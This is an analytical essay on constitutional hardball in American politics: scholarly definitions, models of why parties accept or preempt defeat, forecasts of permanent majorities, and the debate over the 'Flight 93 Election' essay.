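# Constitutional hardball and the fear of the other side's permanent majority

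## What constitutional hardball is

Constitutional hardball is a term from American legal scholarship for political moves that the law allows, or arguably allows, but that break settled understandings of how officials use their powers. One well-known case began in February 2016, when Justice Antonin Scalia died and left a seat open on the United States Supreme Court with more than eleven months left in Barack Obama's presidency. Obama nominated Merrick Garland, a federal appeals judge, on 16 March. The Republicans who controlled the Senate refused to give Garland a hearing and resolved to block anyone else Obama might name. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to such appointments but sets no deadline for it, so no court was likely to order a vote. By long custom, though, the Senate had dealt with a president's nominees in reasonable time. Donald Trump won the election that November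 and filled the seat with Neil Gorsuch. The law professors Joseph Fishkin and David Pozen call the blockade a classic example in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* (2018).

The term is older than that fight. The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet introduced it in *Constitutional Hardball* (2004) for a practice with three features. Players can defend the move under standard constitutional doctrine, "though sometimes only barely so". The move conflicts with what he calls pre-constitutional understandings, the unstated assumptions that a written constitution needs in order to work. And the players believe the stakes are extremely high, up to control of the whole national government. His examples came from both parties: the Republican impeachment of Bill Clinton, the Democratic obstruction of George W. Bush's judicial nominees in 2002 and 2003, and Republican mid-decade efforts in 2003 to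 redraw congressional districts in Colorado and Texas.

Tushnet's definition of hardball includes fear of lasting defeat, since players expect that losing would be a "serious, perhaps permanent setback to the political positions they hold". Elsewhere he also ties the practice to hope, because he thinks it occurs when political actors see a chance to transform the constitutional order permanently. A party that thinks the order could be transformed has reason to fear that its opponents will do it instead. The definition depends only on what the players believe, so a party can play hardball out of fear of permanent defeat even if that fear is badly mistaken.

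### How far the term stretches

Fishkin and Pozen keep most of this but broaden it. On their account, an act can qualify if it violates or strains, for partisan ends, a constitutional convention, which is an unwritten rule that officials follow out of a sense of obligation and that courts do not enforce. Examples include the government shutdowns that congressional Republicans used in 1995 and 1996 to gain leverage over Clinton, and the sessions of a few moments each that Senate Democrats began holding in 2007 to keep the Senate from formally recessing, so that Bush could not appoint officials in its absence. An act can also qualify if the other side reasonably views it as an attempt to shift the accepted meaning of the Constitution in an unusually aggressive or self-entrenching way. Many liberals saw the early lawsuits against Obama's health insurance law this way, and many conservatives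 took the same view of his programs deferring the deportation of large groups of unauthorized immigrants.

The phrase "reasonably views" makes the category depend partly on how opponents read a move. Even in the Garland case, some argued that the refusal was within convention because the Senate had stonewalled many lower-court and executive nominees before. Whether that argument works depends on how broadly one describes the custom, and no neutral arbiter exists to settle the question.

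Fishkin and Pozen also decline to treat hardball as bad in itself, because some settled understandings deserve to be broken. Jed Shugerman, another law professor, raised the opposite worry in *Hardball vs. Beanball* (2019), arguing that some moves are so much worse than the rest that they need their own name. He borrowed "beanball", a baseball pitch thrown at the batter's head, for fundamentally antidemocratic tactics meant to knock opponents out of the game, with voter suppression as his model case. In their reply, *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball* (2019), Fishkin and Pozen doubt that anyone can clearly separate the two and would rather call beanball a subset of hardball, but they accept the underlying point and illustrate it with two cases. In the first, a Senate majority drops the "blue slip", a custom that let senators block certain judges from their home states. This is hardball and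 may sour relations for years, but the custom was of doubtful democratic value. In the second, election officials purge the voter rolls by crudely matching names and birthdays, knowing that the people they remove by mistake will mostly be the other party's voters. Unlike dropping the blue slip, the purge takes away the injured side's means of responding at the next election.

In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt name two unwritten norms that they think hold a democracy together. Mutual toleration means that rival parties accept each other as legitimate contenders for power, however much they dislike each other's plans. Forbearance means not using a legal power to the full, out of respect for an unwritten rule. Hardball is a failure of forbearance. The two norms support each other, since restraint comes easily toward a rival whose victory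 one could accept but seems foolish toward one whose victory would seem ruinous. According to Wikipedia's entry on constitutional hardball, Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that Argentina under Juan Perón and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez moved to authoritarian rule partly through hardball, with both presidents using legal means to remake the courts. Those cases show that the fear has some basis, but not how often hardball leads to authoritarian rule, because the many episodes that fizzled out get less attention.

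### Entrenching a policy and entrenching a party

In Tushnet's account, the players fear a permanent setback to their positions, which is different from never being able to win office again. People arguing about permanent majorities often confuse the two.

Entrenchment means changing rules or institutions so that one's power or policies are hard to remove by winning ordinary elections. Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, point out that lawyers notice it mostly when it is formal, as with a gerrymander (a district map drawn for partisan advantage) or a statute with a clause forbidding its repeal. Politicians can get the same result with ordinary legislation. Social Security, the federal pension program, has no legal protection against repeal, but Franklin Roosevelt designed it so that its beneficiaries would defend it, and boasted that "no damn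 politician" could ever scrap it. None has, although his opponents remained free to win elections and Republicans have won the presidency many times since.

In 2011, Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply cut back the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which tend to fund and staff Democratic campaigns, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. The party's state senate leader said openly that without the unions' money, Obama would have a much harder time getting elected. The law never mentioned elections, but it was an attempt to tilt future ones toward Republicans. It fell well short of creating a permanent majority, since Obama carried Wisconsin in 2012 and a Democrat won the governorship in 2018.

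The two kinds overlap in practice. Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that has passed strict climate regulation and expects to lose power soon. It could protect the policy directly, for example by handing authority to a sympathetic agency, or it could rewrite election law in its own favor so that it stays in office. Its opponents would see the second plan as an attack on democracy, even if the coalition cared only about emissions. A party that loses on policy can campaign against the policy at the next election, but a party that can no longer win has no remedy within the rules. The prospect of being shut out makes it look reasonable to break a rule before the other side does, a logic that game theorists have since modelled.

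Levinson and Sachs define entrenchment, at its most general, as political change becoming harder than it otherwise would, or *should*, be. People disagree about how hard it should be, which complicates nearly every accusation of entrenchment. Constitutions entrench things on purpose, and most citizens approve. Levinson and Sachs come to doubt that the concept has a clear outer boundary. A party that looks for evidence that its rivals are entrenching themselves will therefore usually find some.

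### Do Republicans play more of it?

Once hardball starts, each side tends to say that the other broke the rules first, which, as Tushnet notes, makes breaking them again seem less serious. His account suggests that the two parties have played hardball about equally over time. Fishkin and Pozen accept that hardball invites retaliation and that both parties play it, but they argue that Republican officeholders have played it more often and harder since about the mid-1990s, when Newt Gingrich led the Republicans to control of the House of Representatives.

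Their evidence is a list of tactics each party has used. The Republican list includes government shutdowns, repeated threats to default on the national debt, mid-decade redistricting, laws restricting access to voting, and Senate delaying tactics on an unprecedented scale. In the forty years before Obama, senators forced a procedural vote on fewer than one judicial nominee a year; between 2009 and 2013 they did so on more than seven a year. The Democratic list is shorter: Clinton's claims of executive privilege, filibusters of Bush's appeals court nominees, the 2013 change to Senate rules, and Obama's deportation deferrals. They concede that the balance is fairly even on appeals court nominations, that many conservatives date the trouble to the Senate's rejection of Robert Bork for the Supreme Court in 1987, and that the imbalance may have run the other way in the 1930s. Their strongest point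 is that Republicans adopted Democratic tactics, while Democrats did not adopt several Republican ones. Impeaching a president was one of those when they wrote in 2018, but House Democrats impeached Trump in 2019 and again in 2021.

David Bernstein, a law professor and persistent critic of the Obama administration, replied in *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much* (2018). As Fishkin and Pozen report his argument, he thinks the imbalance disappears once one adds Democratic cases they left out, chiefly Obama's executive actions and especially the Iran nuclear deal, and splits the blame for shutdowns between Congress and the president. Bernstein says that, on a purely constitutional view, a president who vetoes a spending bill passed by Congress has shut down the government. More broadly, he doubts that assigning responsibility for such acts can be more than a matter of opinion.

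Fishkin and Pozen had already conceded much of that doubt. They acknowledge that hardball comes in too many forms to count on a single scale, that every classification requires a judgment about what the custom was, and that their own politics may make them quicker to notice offenses on the right. They reply that one side can fight harder than the other even when both fight. For particular episodes they propose evidence that an outsider can check, such as earlier practice, the parties' stated aims, the reactions of informed observers at the time, and which side was demanding a change to the status quo. In the shutdown of 2018–19, House Democrats repeatedly passed funding bills with no new demands attached. Trump held out for $5.7 billion for a border wall and had said in advance, on television, "I am proud to shut down the government for border security."

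This seems right, though limited, and better than giving up. The test can also count against either party. In the 43-day shutdown of autumn 2025, House Republicans passed the stopgap bill without major new demands, and Senate Democrats withheld their votes to seek an extension of expiring health insurance subsidies. Fishkin and Pozen allow an exception for pressing developments since the last budget deal, which Democrats could try to claim, but on a plain reading the demand for change came from their side. Fishkin and Pozen's reply is weaker where it dismisses Bernstein's view of Obama as a product of right-wing media, because their admission about bias applies equally to that judgment. The asymmetry claim is best read as a well-supported interpretation of Congress from roughly 1995 to 2018. Their forecast that the gap would outlast Trump is much less secure.

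One of their explanations for the gap, which relates directly to the fear of permanent defeat, is that Republican politicians and broadcasters more often described politics as a struggle for the country's survival. They argue that if enough of an official's supporters see politics this way, the fact that a tactic breaks a convention can be a reason to use it. In 2018 they noticed that Trump's presidency was producing similar talk among liberals, and they left open whether Democratic hardball would follow.

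### The American rules behind the later cases

The Constitution establishes a Supreme Court but lets Congress set the number of justices by ordinary statute. The number has been nine since 1869. Justices serve for life unless they resign or Congress removes them, so a single appointment can shape the law for decades. A party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress could add seats and fill them within months. Franklin Roosevelt proposed a version of this in 1937, but the plan failed.

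Most bills in the Senate need 60 of 100 votes to come to a final vote, so a minority of 41 can block them by filibuster, with a partial exception for budget measures. The threshold comes from the Senate's own rules, which a simple majority can override by setting a new precedent. Democrats did this in 2013 for all nominations except those to the Supreme Court, and Republicans extended the change to the Supreme Court in 2017 to confirm Neil Gorsuch. A simple majority could also end the 60-vote threshold for ordinary bills.

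The states have most of the power over elections. The Constitution lets state legislatures set the times, places and manner of congressional elections, subject to any law that Congress passes to override them. After the census every ten years, the states redraw their House districts. In most states the legislature draws the map, so the winners of one election shape the next. By an unwritten norm, states did this only once a decade, until Republicans in Colorado, Georgia and Texas broke the norm in the 2000s. Pozen (2019), in *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball*, would have a politically neutral body draw the maps, a reform of the type he calls anti-hardball. State and local officials also register the voters and count the ballots, and many of them hold office as members of a party. In 2000 Florida's secretary of state, Katherine Harris, held a leading post in George W. Bush's campaign in the state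 and certified the result that made him president.

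## Why a party that expects permanent defeat may strike first

When the Supreme Court stopped the Florida recount in December 2000, Al Gore, the sitting vice president, conceded the presidency to George W. Bush, although Gore's party still ran the executive branch. The Democrats lost again in 2002 and 2004, then won Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008. The standard explanation in political science is that parties accept defeat because they expect a chance to win later, which suggests that they might stop accepting it if they no longer expect one.

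### Why losers usually accept defeat

The explanation comes mainly from Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who described democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. In his 1991 book, *Democracy and the Market*, he argued that democratic outcomes are temporary because losers keep the right to compete again. Losers who expect a decent chance of winning the next election have a selfish reason to wait for it.

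In a later essay, *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), he reduces the idea to a coin toss. A coin, not necessarily a fair one, decides who governs. The winner takes a share x, which is more than half, the loser takes the rest, and they toss again at the end of the term. The winner can refuse to hold the next toss, and the loser can rebel. If e is the incumbent's chance of winning the next toss, the loser gets 1 − x now plus the value of continuing under the same rules, which falls as e rises. Peace holds if each side expects more from continuing than from a violent conflict, whether or not it values democracy for its own sake.

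An example with invented numbers shows how much the loser's choice depends on e. Suppose the winner takes 0.8 of the total each term, and both sides value each term at 0.9 of the one before it. If every later election is a fair coin toss, today's loser can expect a total of 4.7. If the incumbent is certain to win every time, the loser can expect 2. A loser who values fighting at 3 will therefore accept defeat in the first case but fight in the second, even though the winner's share is the same in both.

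Przeworski thinks a permanent winner could not secure peace by promising the loser a generous share, because no contract can cover every situation, and whoever decides the uncovered cases can use that power to weaken the other side until it can no longer enforce the bargain. Taking turns in power solves the problem, since each side then decides those cases only for a while. This is the best reason for treating permanent defeat as different in kind from a long run of ordinary defeats.

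He has some evidence that turnover matters. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and they were most stable when the head of government changed more often than every five years but less often than every two. He also says that income matters far more. As of 1999, no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, when its income was $6,055 a head in 1985 dollars. The United States is far richer than that, so the record of outright collapses is a poor guide to what its parties have to fear from each other.

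Elected governments can also dismantle a democracy from within. Milan Svolik's *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019) examined the 197 times between 1973 and 2018 that Freedom House, which rates political liberty, moved a country down from Free or Partly Free. Elected incumbents who subverted their own democracies accounted for 88 of these downgrades and military coups for 46. Since the 2000s, such incumbents have been behind four of every five democratic breakdowns. They usually work gradually, over several elections, using procedures the constitution allows. A losing party in such a country may see its chance of winning shrink without any single moment at which to rebel.

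Suspicion alone can set off the same process. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* (2023), an explainer on Przeworski's argument, gives the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an example. If one party's leaders try to overturn an election they lost, the other party's leaders may guess that they could never win again if those people returned to power. They then become less willing to keep the rules themselves, which makes the first party less confident that it could win again.

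In *Polyarchy* (1971), a study of how regimes come to permit opposition, Robert Dahl reasons that a government weighs the expected costs of tolerating its opponents against the costs of suppressing them. The costs of toleration rise as the conflict between the two sharpens. The more the costs of suppression exceed those of toleration, the better the chances of a competitive regime. The safest condition is "mutual security", in which the government's costs of toleration are low and its costs of suppression are high. A party that expects its rivals to govern for four years has to count the cost of four years of their policies. If it expects them to govern permanently, the cost of toleration jumps, even though the rivals' program is the same.

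### How fear of revenge restrains a party

Dahl wrote about governments that suppress the opposition, and Przeworski about losers who take up arms. American parties mostly do neither. In *Democracy by Deterrence* (2022), Gretchen Helmke, Mary Kroeger and Jack Paine apply similar reasoning to lawful tactics. They argue that when a party in office passes up a legal way to improve its chances at the next election, it does so because it fears retaliation by the other party.

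The model applies where politicians reliably obey an established constitution, so elections take place on schedule and the army stays out of them. But the constitution is incomplete, and the party in office can engage in electoral tilting, which means legally changing election rules in its own favor, for example by redrawing a district map or changing what identification voters must show. Tilting raises the incumbent's chance of staying in power but does not guarantee it, so a party considering tilting must also consider what happens if it loses and its opponents inherit the same powers.

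Helmke and Paine (2022), in *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies*, describe two ways opponents could punish an incumbent that tilts the rules. They could tilt the rules back, or they could pass laws that close the loophole. Either way, the punishment depends on how far the law lets them go. Helmke and colleagues call these legal limits reversion points, because each party would fall back on them if mutual restraint ended. If the law gives both parties about the same room, each can credibly threaten the other, and both hold back. But if the law favors one party enough, that party gains a good deal by tilting the rules and has little to fear afterwards, so restraint breaks down.

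On their account, one party in the United States has more room to distort elections lawfully because some social groups are more exposed than others to such distortions, and those groups vote heavily for the same party. Courts will not let a legislature bar people from voting because of their race or party, but it can bar people with felony convictions or demand photo identification, and both rules fall harder on minority voters. City voters live close together, so packing them into a few lopsided districts is much easier than spreading them out to help the party they support. In the University of Rochester's *Why don't all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?*, Kroeger says that if race did not track party so closely, Republicans would see less to gain from these rules, and deterrence would work better.

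The timing fits reasonably well. Helmke and Paine report that congressional maps were largely neutral between the parties from the 1970s to the 2000s, while both parties were generally making it easier to vote. After the 2010 census, Republican legislatures drew maps that strongly favored their party, and more of them passed photo identification laws. Fishkin and Pozen describe roughly this imbalance in hardball generally, though Bernstein disputes it.

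Opportunity may explain part of this. Republicans won control of many state legislatures in November 2010, just before new maps were due, and a party can only gerrymander where it governs. Helmke and colleagues say they do not aim to rule out other mechanisms. Democrats also tried harder to gerrymander after the 2020 census, though Helmke and Paine note that legal challenges and the concentration of Democratic voters in cities hindered them. Redistricting fights are a natural test of the theory, and Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's newsletter, predicts they will end with both parties drawing maps as aggressively as they can.

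### Protecting a permanent minority

Constitution writers have long given a party that expects to lose every election more weight than its votes would earn. In the argument for this that Helmke and Paine review, conservative parties that drew their core support from the rich had trouble winning once the poor could vote, and extra seats gave them a stake in the system. In Chile, built-in advantages for the right helped persuade Augusto Pinochet's regime to give up power. The majority accepts less political equality in return for peace, on the assumption that the protected party could otherwise overthrow the constitution by force.

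Their objection is that the United States now gets little in return for the bias in its institutions. The Senate gives every state two seats, and since the 1790s about half of the population has been represented by only a fifth of the senators. For most of that time, the extra weight given to small states did not consistently favor one party, but it does now that rural voters are mostly Republican. Senate seats also count toward each state's number of presidential electors, and the Senate confirms judges, so an advantage there extends to the presidency and the courts. Neither party could realistically seize power by force, so on this view the bias is not needed to keep the peace, and it gives the majority party a reason to fear being locked out itself.

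Helmke and Paine concede that it is "premature" to say Republicans have captured the Senate, which Democrats narrowly controlled when the essay appeared in July 2022. Control of the chamber had changed hands more often over the previous four decades than in most of the early and middle twentieth century. The Senate's tilt toward Republicans therefore fell far short of a permanent majority, though a Democrat might fairly reply that Democrats needed large national margins to keep the chamber competitive.

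### When fear works the other way

In the deterrence theory, fear of retaliation holds a party back, and the party with the least to fear breaks the norm. Preemption, which means breaking a rule first because one expects the other side to break it later, seems to contradict this, since fear is the motive for breaking the rule. The two are compatible because the effect of fear depends on what a party expects its opponents to do. If it expects them to behave well as long as it does, and to retaliate if it does not, fear is a reason for restraint. But if it expects them to entrench themselves whatever it does, it gains nothing by holding back. Deterrence therefore requires a credible promise of restraint as well as a credible threat of retaliation, and last-chance politics makes the promise less credible.

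This toy model uses made-up numbers for illustration. Two parties compete for an office worth 1 a term. Each has an even chance of winning any fair election and values each term at 0.9 times the one before it. Permanent rule is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. If elections stay fair forever, the party in office can expect 5.5, because it has this term's 1 for certain and half of the remaining 9. The party out of office can expect 4.5.

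The party in office now worries that its opponent, on first winning, will entrench itself for good. It puts the probability of that at q. If the opponent serves that first term without doing so, elections stay fair from then on. Write R for the value of holding back. The party gets 1 this term. With probability one half it wins the next election and is back where it started, and with probability one half the opponent takes over, which leaves it 4.5 with probability 1 − q and nothing otherwise. So:

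R = 1 + 0.9 × [0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − q) × 4.5]

which simplifies to R = (1 + 2.025(1 − q)) / 0.55. A party that fully trusts its opponent has q = 0 and gets the 5.5 of fair competition. A party that is certain its opponent will entrench gets about 1.8.

The party can instead strike first, which gives it permanent rule, worth 10, with probability s. If the strike fails, the party keeps the 1 from this term and gets nothing afterwards. The expected value of striking is 10s + (1 − s), or 1 + 9s. Striking is better than holding back once q exceeds a threshold that depends on s.

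| Chance that the strike works (s) | Value of striking | Striking pays once q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.8 | 1 (so never) |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

Fear affects a party's decision only in the middle rows. A party with almost no chance of success gains nothing by striking even if it is sure that its opponent will, while a party with a better than even chance gains by striking even if it trusts its opponent completely. In between, a small increase in the chance of success sharply lowers the level of fear needed to make striking worthwhile. Anything that made entrenchment easier, including advanced artificial intelligence, could raise both q and s.

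A party may strike even when both parties would hold back if they knew each other's intentions. Suppose that s is 0.4 for each and that neither intends to entrench itself, so the true q is zero on both sides. Holding back is then worth 5.5 and striking 4.6. But if each believes there is a 30 percent chance that the other will entrench, holding back appears to be worth only about 4.4, so whichever party is in office strikes. It gives up 0.9 in expected value, nearly a whole term of office, to guard against something the other party never intended to do, and it has a 60 percent chance of ruining itself.

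When a party strikes first because it wrongly fears permanent defeat, its opponent sees an attempt at permanent rule and has good reason to think its own suspicions were right. If the strike succeeds, the opponent never gets the term in office in which it would have shown restraint, so nobody discovers the mistake. In surveys, ordinary partisans do misjudge each other in roughly this way, although party leaders may have better information than their voters.

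### Where the argument is weak

The toy model assumes that the opponent's attempt at entrenchment always works, while one's own works only with probability s. Suppose instead that the opponent could also fail, and that failure would ruin it just as thoroughly and leave one's own party in office for good. If the opponent's attempt would work half the time, facing one would be worth the same 4.5 as being out of office under fair elections. If it would work less often, being attacked would be an advantage. So fear gives a party a reason to strike only if it thinks the other side's attempt would probably succeed. But a party whose own strike would probably succeed would find striking worthwhile even without fear. Two equally capable parties therefore never have a purely preemptive reason to strike in this version. For both to think they have one, each must believe that the other would be better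 at seizing power, and at least one of them must be wrong.

One party's fear can still be reasonable if the law gives its opponent more room to tilt elections, as Helmke and colleagues argue it does. But that party also tends to have the weaker case for striking first, because the same legal disadvantage makes its strike less likely to work. With s at 0.2, it would have to be about 73 percent sure of its opponent's intentions before striking made sense.

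The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a failed strike ruins the party forever. Suppose instead that the party loses only the next election, after which fair competition resumes and the opponent takes no revenge. A failed strike is then worth 5.05, and striking is the better choice once s exceeds about 0.09, even for a party that trusts its opponent completely. Without a serious penalty for failure, the party has little reason for restraint. Most real hardball is closer to this mild case. Senators did not expect a failed Garland blockade to shut Republicans out of office permanently. But the blockade also offered less than permanent rule, so the mild case overstates the temptation to strike.

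Much of the penalty has to come from voters, whom the model leaves out. Svolik and his collaborators showed people in Turkey, Venezuela and the United States pairs of hypothetical candidates, some of whom were randomly assigned a position that violated a democratic principle. Candidates with such a position lost up to 35 percent of the vote, more than enough to lose most races. But the punishment shrank when the candidates were far apart on policy or party, or when the electorate was sharply divided. In the American experiment, only independents who leaned toward a party deserted its undemocratic candidate in large enough numbers to cause a defeat. These were stated choices, not real votes, so the sizes of the effects deserve little trust. But their direction is bad for deterrence because, as Svolik reads it, voters punish least in polarized societies, where the fear of permanent defeat is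 also likely to be strongest.

Goldstein and Schumock (2024), in *The Weight of Precedent*, model an executive and the executive's own party as separate actors who may differ in patience, and find that a party's ability to hold its leader to account matters for whether informal limits survive. Their historical case is the tradition that American presidents served no more than two terms. In the toy model, patience makes an actor more willing to strike. If s is 0.4 and a leader values the next term at only half of the present one, the threshold for striking rises from 0.24 to 0.6, because the leader gives less weight to permanent exclusion, which lies in the future. A party's long-term strategists might therefore be quicker to preempt than a president in a final term. This result runs against the common intuition that patience protects norms, and it holds only because the model attaches no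 immediate penalty to a strike.

Hardball usually has a downside, and the political scientist Sean Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, gives the best account of one that parties could easily miss. In his view, democracy survives partly because officeholders expect mass resistance if they cancel an election or refuse to leave office. People join such resistance only if they expect enough others to join, so they need to know that their neighbors would recognize an abuse and act on it. When an official does something that is within the rules but that many people think breaks them, some citizens protest and others don't. The protesters cannot tell whether the others sincerely thought the move was legitimate or would have accepted anything from their own party. When a real abuse comes later, people are less sure that others will resist, so resistance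 is harder to organize.

In the toy model, one can subtract this harm from the value of striking. A harm equal to one term in office raises the threshold from 0.49 to 0.76 when s is 0.3, and from 0.24 to 0.52 when s is 0.4. But the harm falls on the whole country, and a party that cares only about office will not count it. Such a party might even see it as a benefit, since Ingham points out that a would-be autocrat has reason to look for moves of doubtful legitimacy. He also denies that democrats should always hold back. Restraint can protect citizens' ability to act together while damaging democracy in some other way, for instance by leaving an unfair rule in place, and his theory does not settle which matters more. He calls this the "Democrat's Dilemma". It seems right to leave it open, but this means the theory has no general principle that forbids a party from striking.

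The model also treats q as a fixed number, so the opponent's plans cannot respond to anything. Goldstein and Schumock (2025) find that a party's willingness to violate norms while in office depends on what it expects from the party out of power, and the party out of power presumably reasons the same way. A party can lower its rival's estimate of q, for example by supporting a reform that would bind both of them, or raise it by announcing that this will be the last election its opponents ever win. Growing polarization can even make norms easier to uphold in Giovanna Invernizzi and Michael Ting's model of norms and checks and balances, according to Collegio Carlo Alberto's *Giovanna Invernizzi publishes in the American Journal of Political Science*. That is plausible if a hostile rival makes a party more afraid of a breakdown of restraint as well as of the next defeat. Helmke and colleagues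 point to a different danger, the sorting of vulnerable groups into one party, which can happen without the parties moving further apart on policy.

The most practical weakness is that nobody outside a party can observe its q. A party that only wants permanent power has reason to say that its opponents are about to seize it, and it will sound the same as a party that is really afraid. The table shows that when a strike is likely to work, a party gains from it even with little or no fear, so the claim to have struck out of fear is least convincing when it comes from the side with the best chance of success. A claim of fear is more believable if the party also backs a rule that would stop both sides, because a party that wanted only to win would not want such a rule. Outsiders can also check how often earlier predictions of a permanent majority came true.

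## Forecasts of permanent majorities and "last chance" elections

American writers have predicted lasting majorities since at least 1969, long enough to compare their forecasts with later elections. They give three main reasons why a defeat would last. The first is demographic: groups that favor the other party are growing, so one's own party will soon be unable to reach half the vote. The second is that the other party will rewrite the rules once it wins, changing who can vote or how votes become seats. The third is that the other side will capture institutions that ought to be neutral, such as courts, prosecutors, the press and the army, so that elections continue but no longer threaten anyone in office. Voters can prove a demographic forecast wrong by changing their minds, but stopping a rule change usually takes a court, a legislature or mass protest.

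### Majorities that were going to last

The best-known early forecast was *The emerging Republican majority* (Phillips, 1969), by Kevin Phillips, who worked in Richard Nixon's White House. Phillips argued that Southern whites, Catholics, Northern blue-collar workers and the suburbs of the South and West were forming a new coalition. Polsby (1969), in *An Emerging Republican Majority?*, thought the book could have taken its epigraph from George Wallace, the segregationist who had run for president the year before: "They's more of us than they is of them." Kirkus Reviews (1969) noted Phillips's theory that one party dominates American politics for thirty or forty years at a time, so he was not claiming that the majority would be permanent. He was largely right about the presidency, since Republicans won five of the six presidential elections from 1968 to 1988, but Democrats held the House until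 the 1994 elections.

In *The Emerging Democratic Majority* (2002), the journalist John Judis and the political scientist Ruy Teixeira forecast that nonwhite voters, professionals and other growing groups would give Democrats a majority by the end of the decade. Two months after the book came out, Republicans won control of the Senate and enlarged their House majority. Teixeira restated the forecast in *Deciphering the democrats' debacle*, writing that the majority would come "very probably", though "not certainly", if the party had decent leaders. A reply published by Brookings pointed out that any party that keeps losing groups and does nothing about it will end up in the minority, and that Democrats were then losing union households, white men and stay-at-home mothers.

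For a while the forecast seemed to come true. Democrats took Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008, and they won the most votes in every presidential election from 2008 to 2020. But they lost the House in 2010 and the Senate in 2014, and Hot Air's *John Judis* (2015) reports that Judis was backing away from the thesis by early 2015. He and Teixeira had expected Florida to become safely Democratic, but it stayed Republican in 2020, helped by what the conservative Capital Research Center describes as massive swings to the party in heavily Hispanic Miami-Dade County.

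Both men eventually disavowed the thesis, for different reasons, according to the Wikipedia entry on *The Emerging Democratic Majority*. In November 2024 Teixeira said that the majority had depended on a "progressive centrism" that the party maintained from Bill Clinton's presidency to the start of Barack Obama's second term and then dropped. This condition makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, because any failure can be blamed on the party's leadership, though it was part of the thesis from the start.

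Republicans had their own forecast of a lasting majority in the same years. According to The Nation's *Is the Democratic Majority Still Emerging or Slipping Away?*, people often spoke of a permanent Republican majority after the 2002 and 2004 elections. Karl Rove, George W. Bush's chief strategist, hoped to build one as durable as the majority that followed William McKinley's victory in 1896. He relied more on policy than on population trends, and wanted to win over Hispanic voters partly through immigration reform. Republicans in Congress helped defeat that reform, and Democrats won both houses in 2006.

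Sean Trende, an elections analyst quoted by Capital Research Center, gives the best general reason why such majorities fail. Governing forces a party to choose among the members of its coalition, and the other side can then win over those who lose out. Parties also tend to read a win as proof that the argument is settled. Some Democrats concluded from the 2002 book that they could do as they liked on cultural questions without losing votes, although its authors had expressly disclaimed that reading. Some conservatives took the forecast just as literally and saw it as a threat.

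### The Flight 93 argument

On 5 September 2016 the *Claremont Review of Books*, a conservative journal, published *The Flight 93 Election* by Michael Anton, writing as Publius Decius Mus. On 11 September 2001, passengers on United Flight 93 fought their hijackers, and the plane crashed before reaching its target, killing everyone aboard. Anton told conservatives that they faced the same choice: "charge the cockpit or you die." He admitted that Donald Trump might be unable to fly the plane, but said a Hillary Clinton presidency would certainly be fatal.

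Anton argued that immigration made the electorate more Democratic at every election, and that this was the main reason the Democrats and their allies believed they were close to a "permanent victory". He expected them to stop pretending to respect constitutional limits once they had it. In his view, they already controlled the universities and the press, and Republicans had little to lose by gambling because they still won midterms but did nothing with them. If Trump lost, Anton could foresee only Caesarism, secession, collapse, or a long period of liberal managerial rule that would end in one of those.

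Each of these claims removes a reason for restraint. If the other side will drop the rules whatever happens, keeping them brings nothing in return, and if the electorate gets worse every four years, it is foolish to wait for a better candidate. Above all, if losing means death, a failed gamble leaves the party no worse off. In the toy model, a party certain that its opponent would entrench itself still valued holding back at about 1.8 terms in office, so a strike with less than about a 9 percent chance of success was not worthwhile. Anton puts the value of holding back at zero, which makes a strike with any chance of success worthwhile. His argument therefore gives no grounds for rejecting a tactic as too reckless or too dishonest, because the damage would fall on a future that he already considers lost.

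Anton recommended only a vote for Trump, and he complained, with some justice, that critics wrote as if he had urged something more daring. But voters can choose a flawed candidate because the other seems worse, without believing that they face certain death. His premise supports much more than he asked for, including refusing to accept a lost election. In March 2021, RealClearPolicy's *Claremont's Constitutional Crisis* proposed the name "the Flight 93 riot" for the attack on the Capitol that January. The name is a gibe and isn't evidence that the rioters had read Anton, but people who believed that the country was about to be lost for good had the same reason to ignore the risks.

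Anton soon described a milder outcome than death. Answering his critics in the Claremont Review of Books on 13 September, he wrote that under Clinton things would "mostly look the same" and that life would be pleasant for many people, perhaps including him. Elections would go on, but "only one party will really matter", and a Republican could win perhaps once in a generation by moving left. This is mainly a forecast of entrenched policy, with a secondary claim about elections, and it is hard to see why it would justify a risk he had compared to storming a cockpit. The forecast is also hard to disprove, because any Republican who won could be counted as one of the "neutered" kind.

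Other conservatives objected at once. Bill Kristol, an editor and prominent opponent of Trump, called the essay "garden-variety sophistry" and its use of the dead passengers disgusting, the Washington Examiner (2016) reported. The columnist Michael Gerson, borrowing a phrase from Yuval Levin, accused Anton of "despairing contempt for our country", according to First Things' *The Dishonest Capitulation of Michael Gerson*. These objections concerned tone and loyalty rather than the essay's logic.

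William Voegeli criticized the hijacked-plane analogy in the Claremont Review of Books on 19 September. Desperate acts make sense if, but "only if", terrorists really have taken the plane, he wrote. Storming the cockpit is a catastrophic mistake when the pilot is merely bad at flying and headed somewhere that many passengers dislike. He also disputed the claim that conservatives had nothing to lose, pointing out that Republicans held their highest share of state legislative seats in over 80 years and more House seats than at any time since the New Deal. He repeated Ross Douthat's warning that a failed president can hurt his own party more than its opponents could. Voegeli still meant to vote for Trump, because he expected Clinton to win and wanted her margin to be small.

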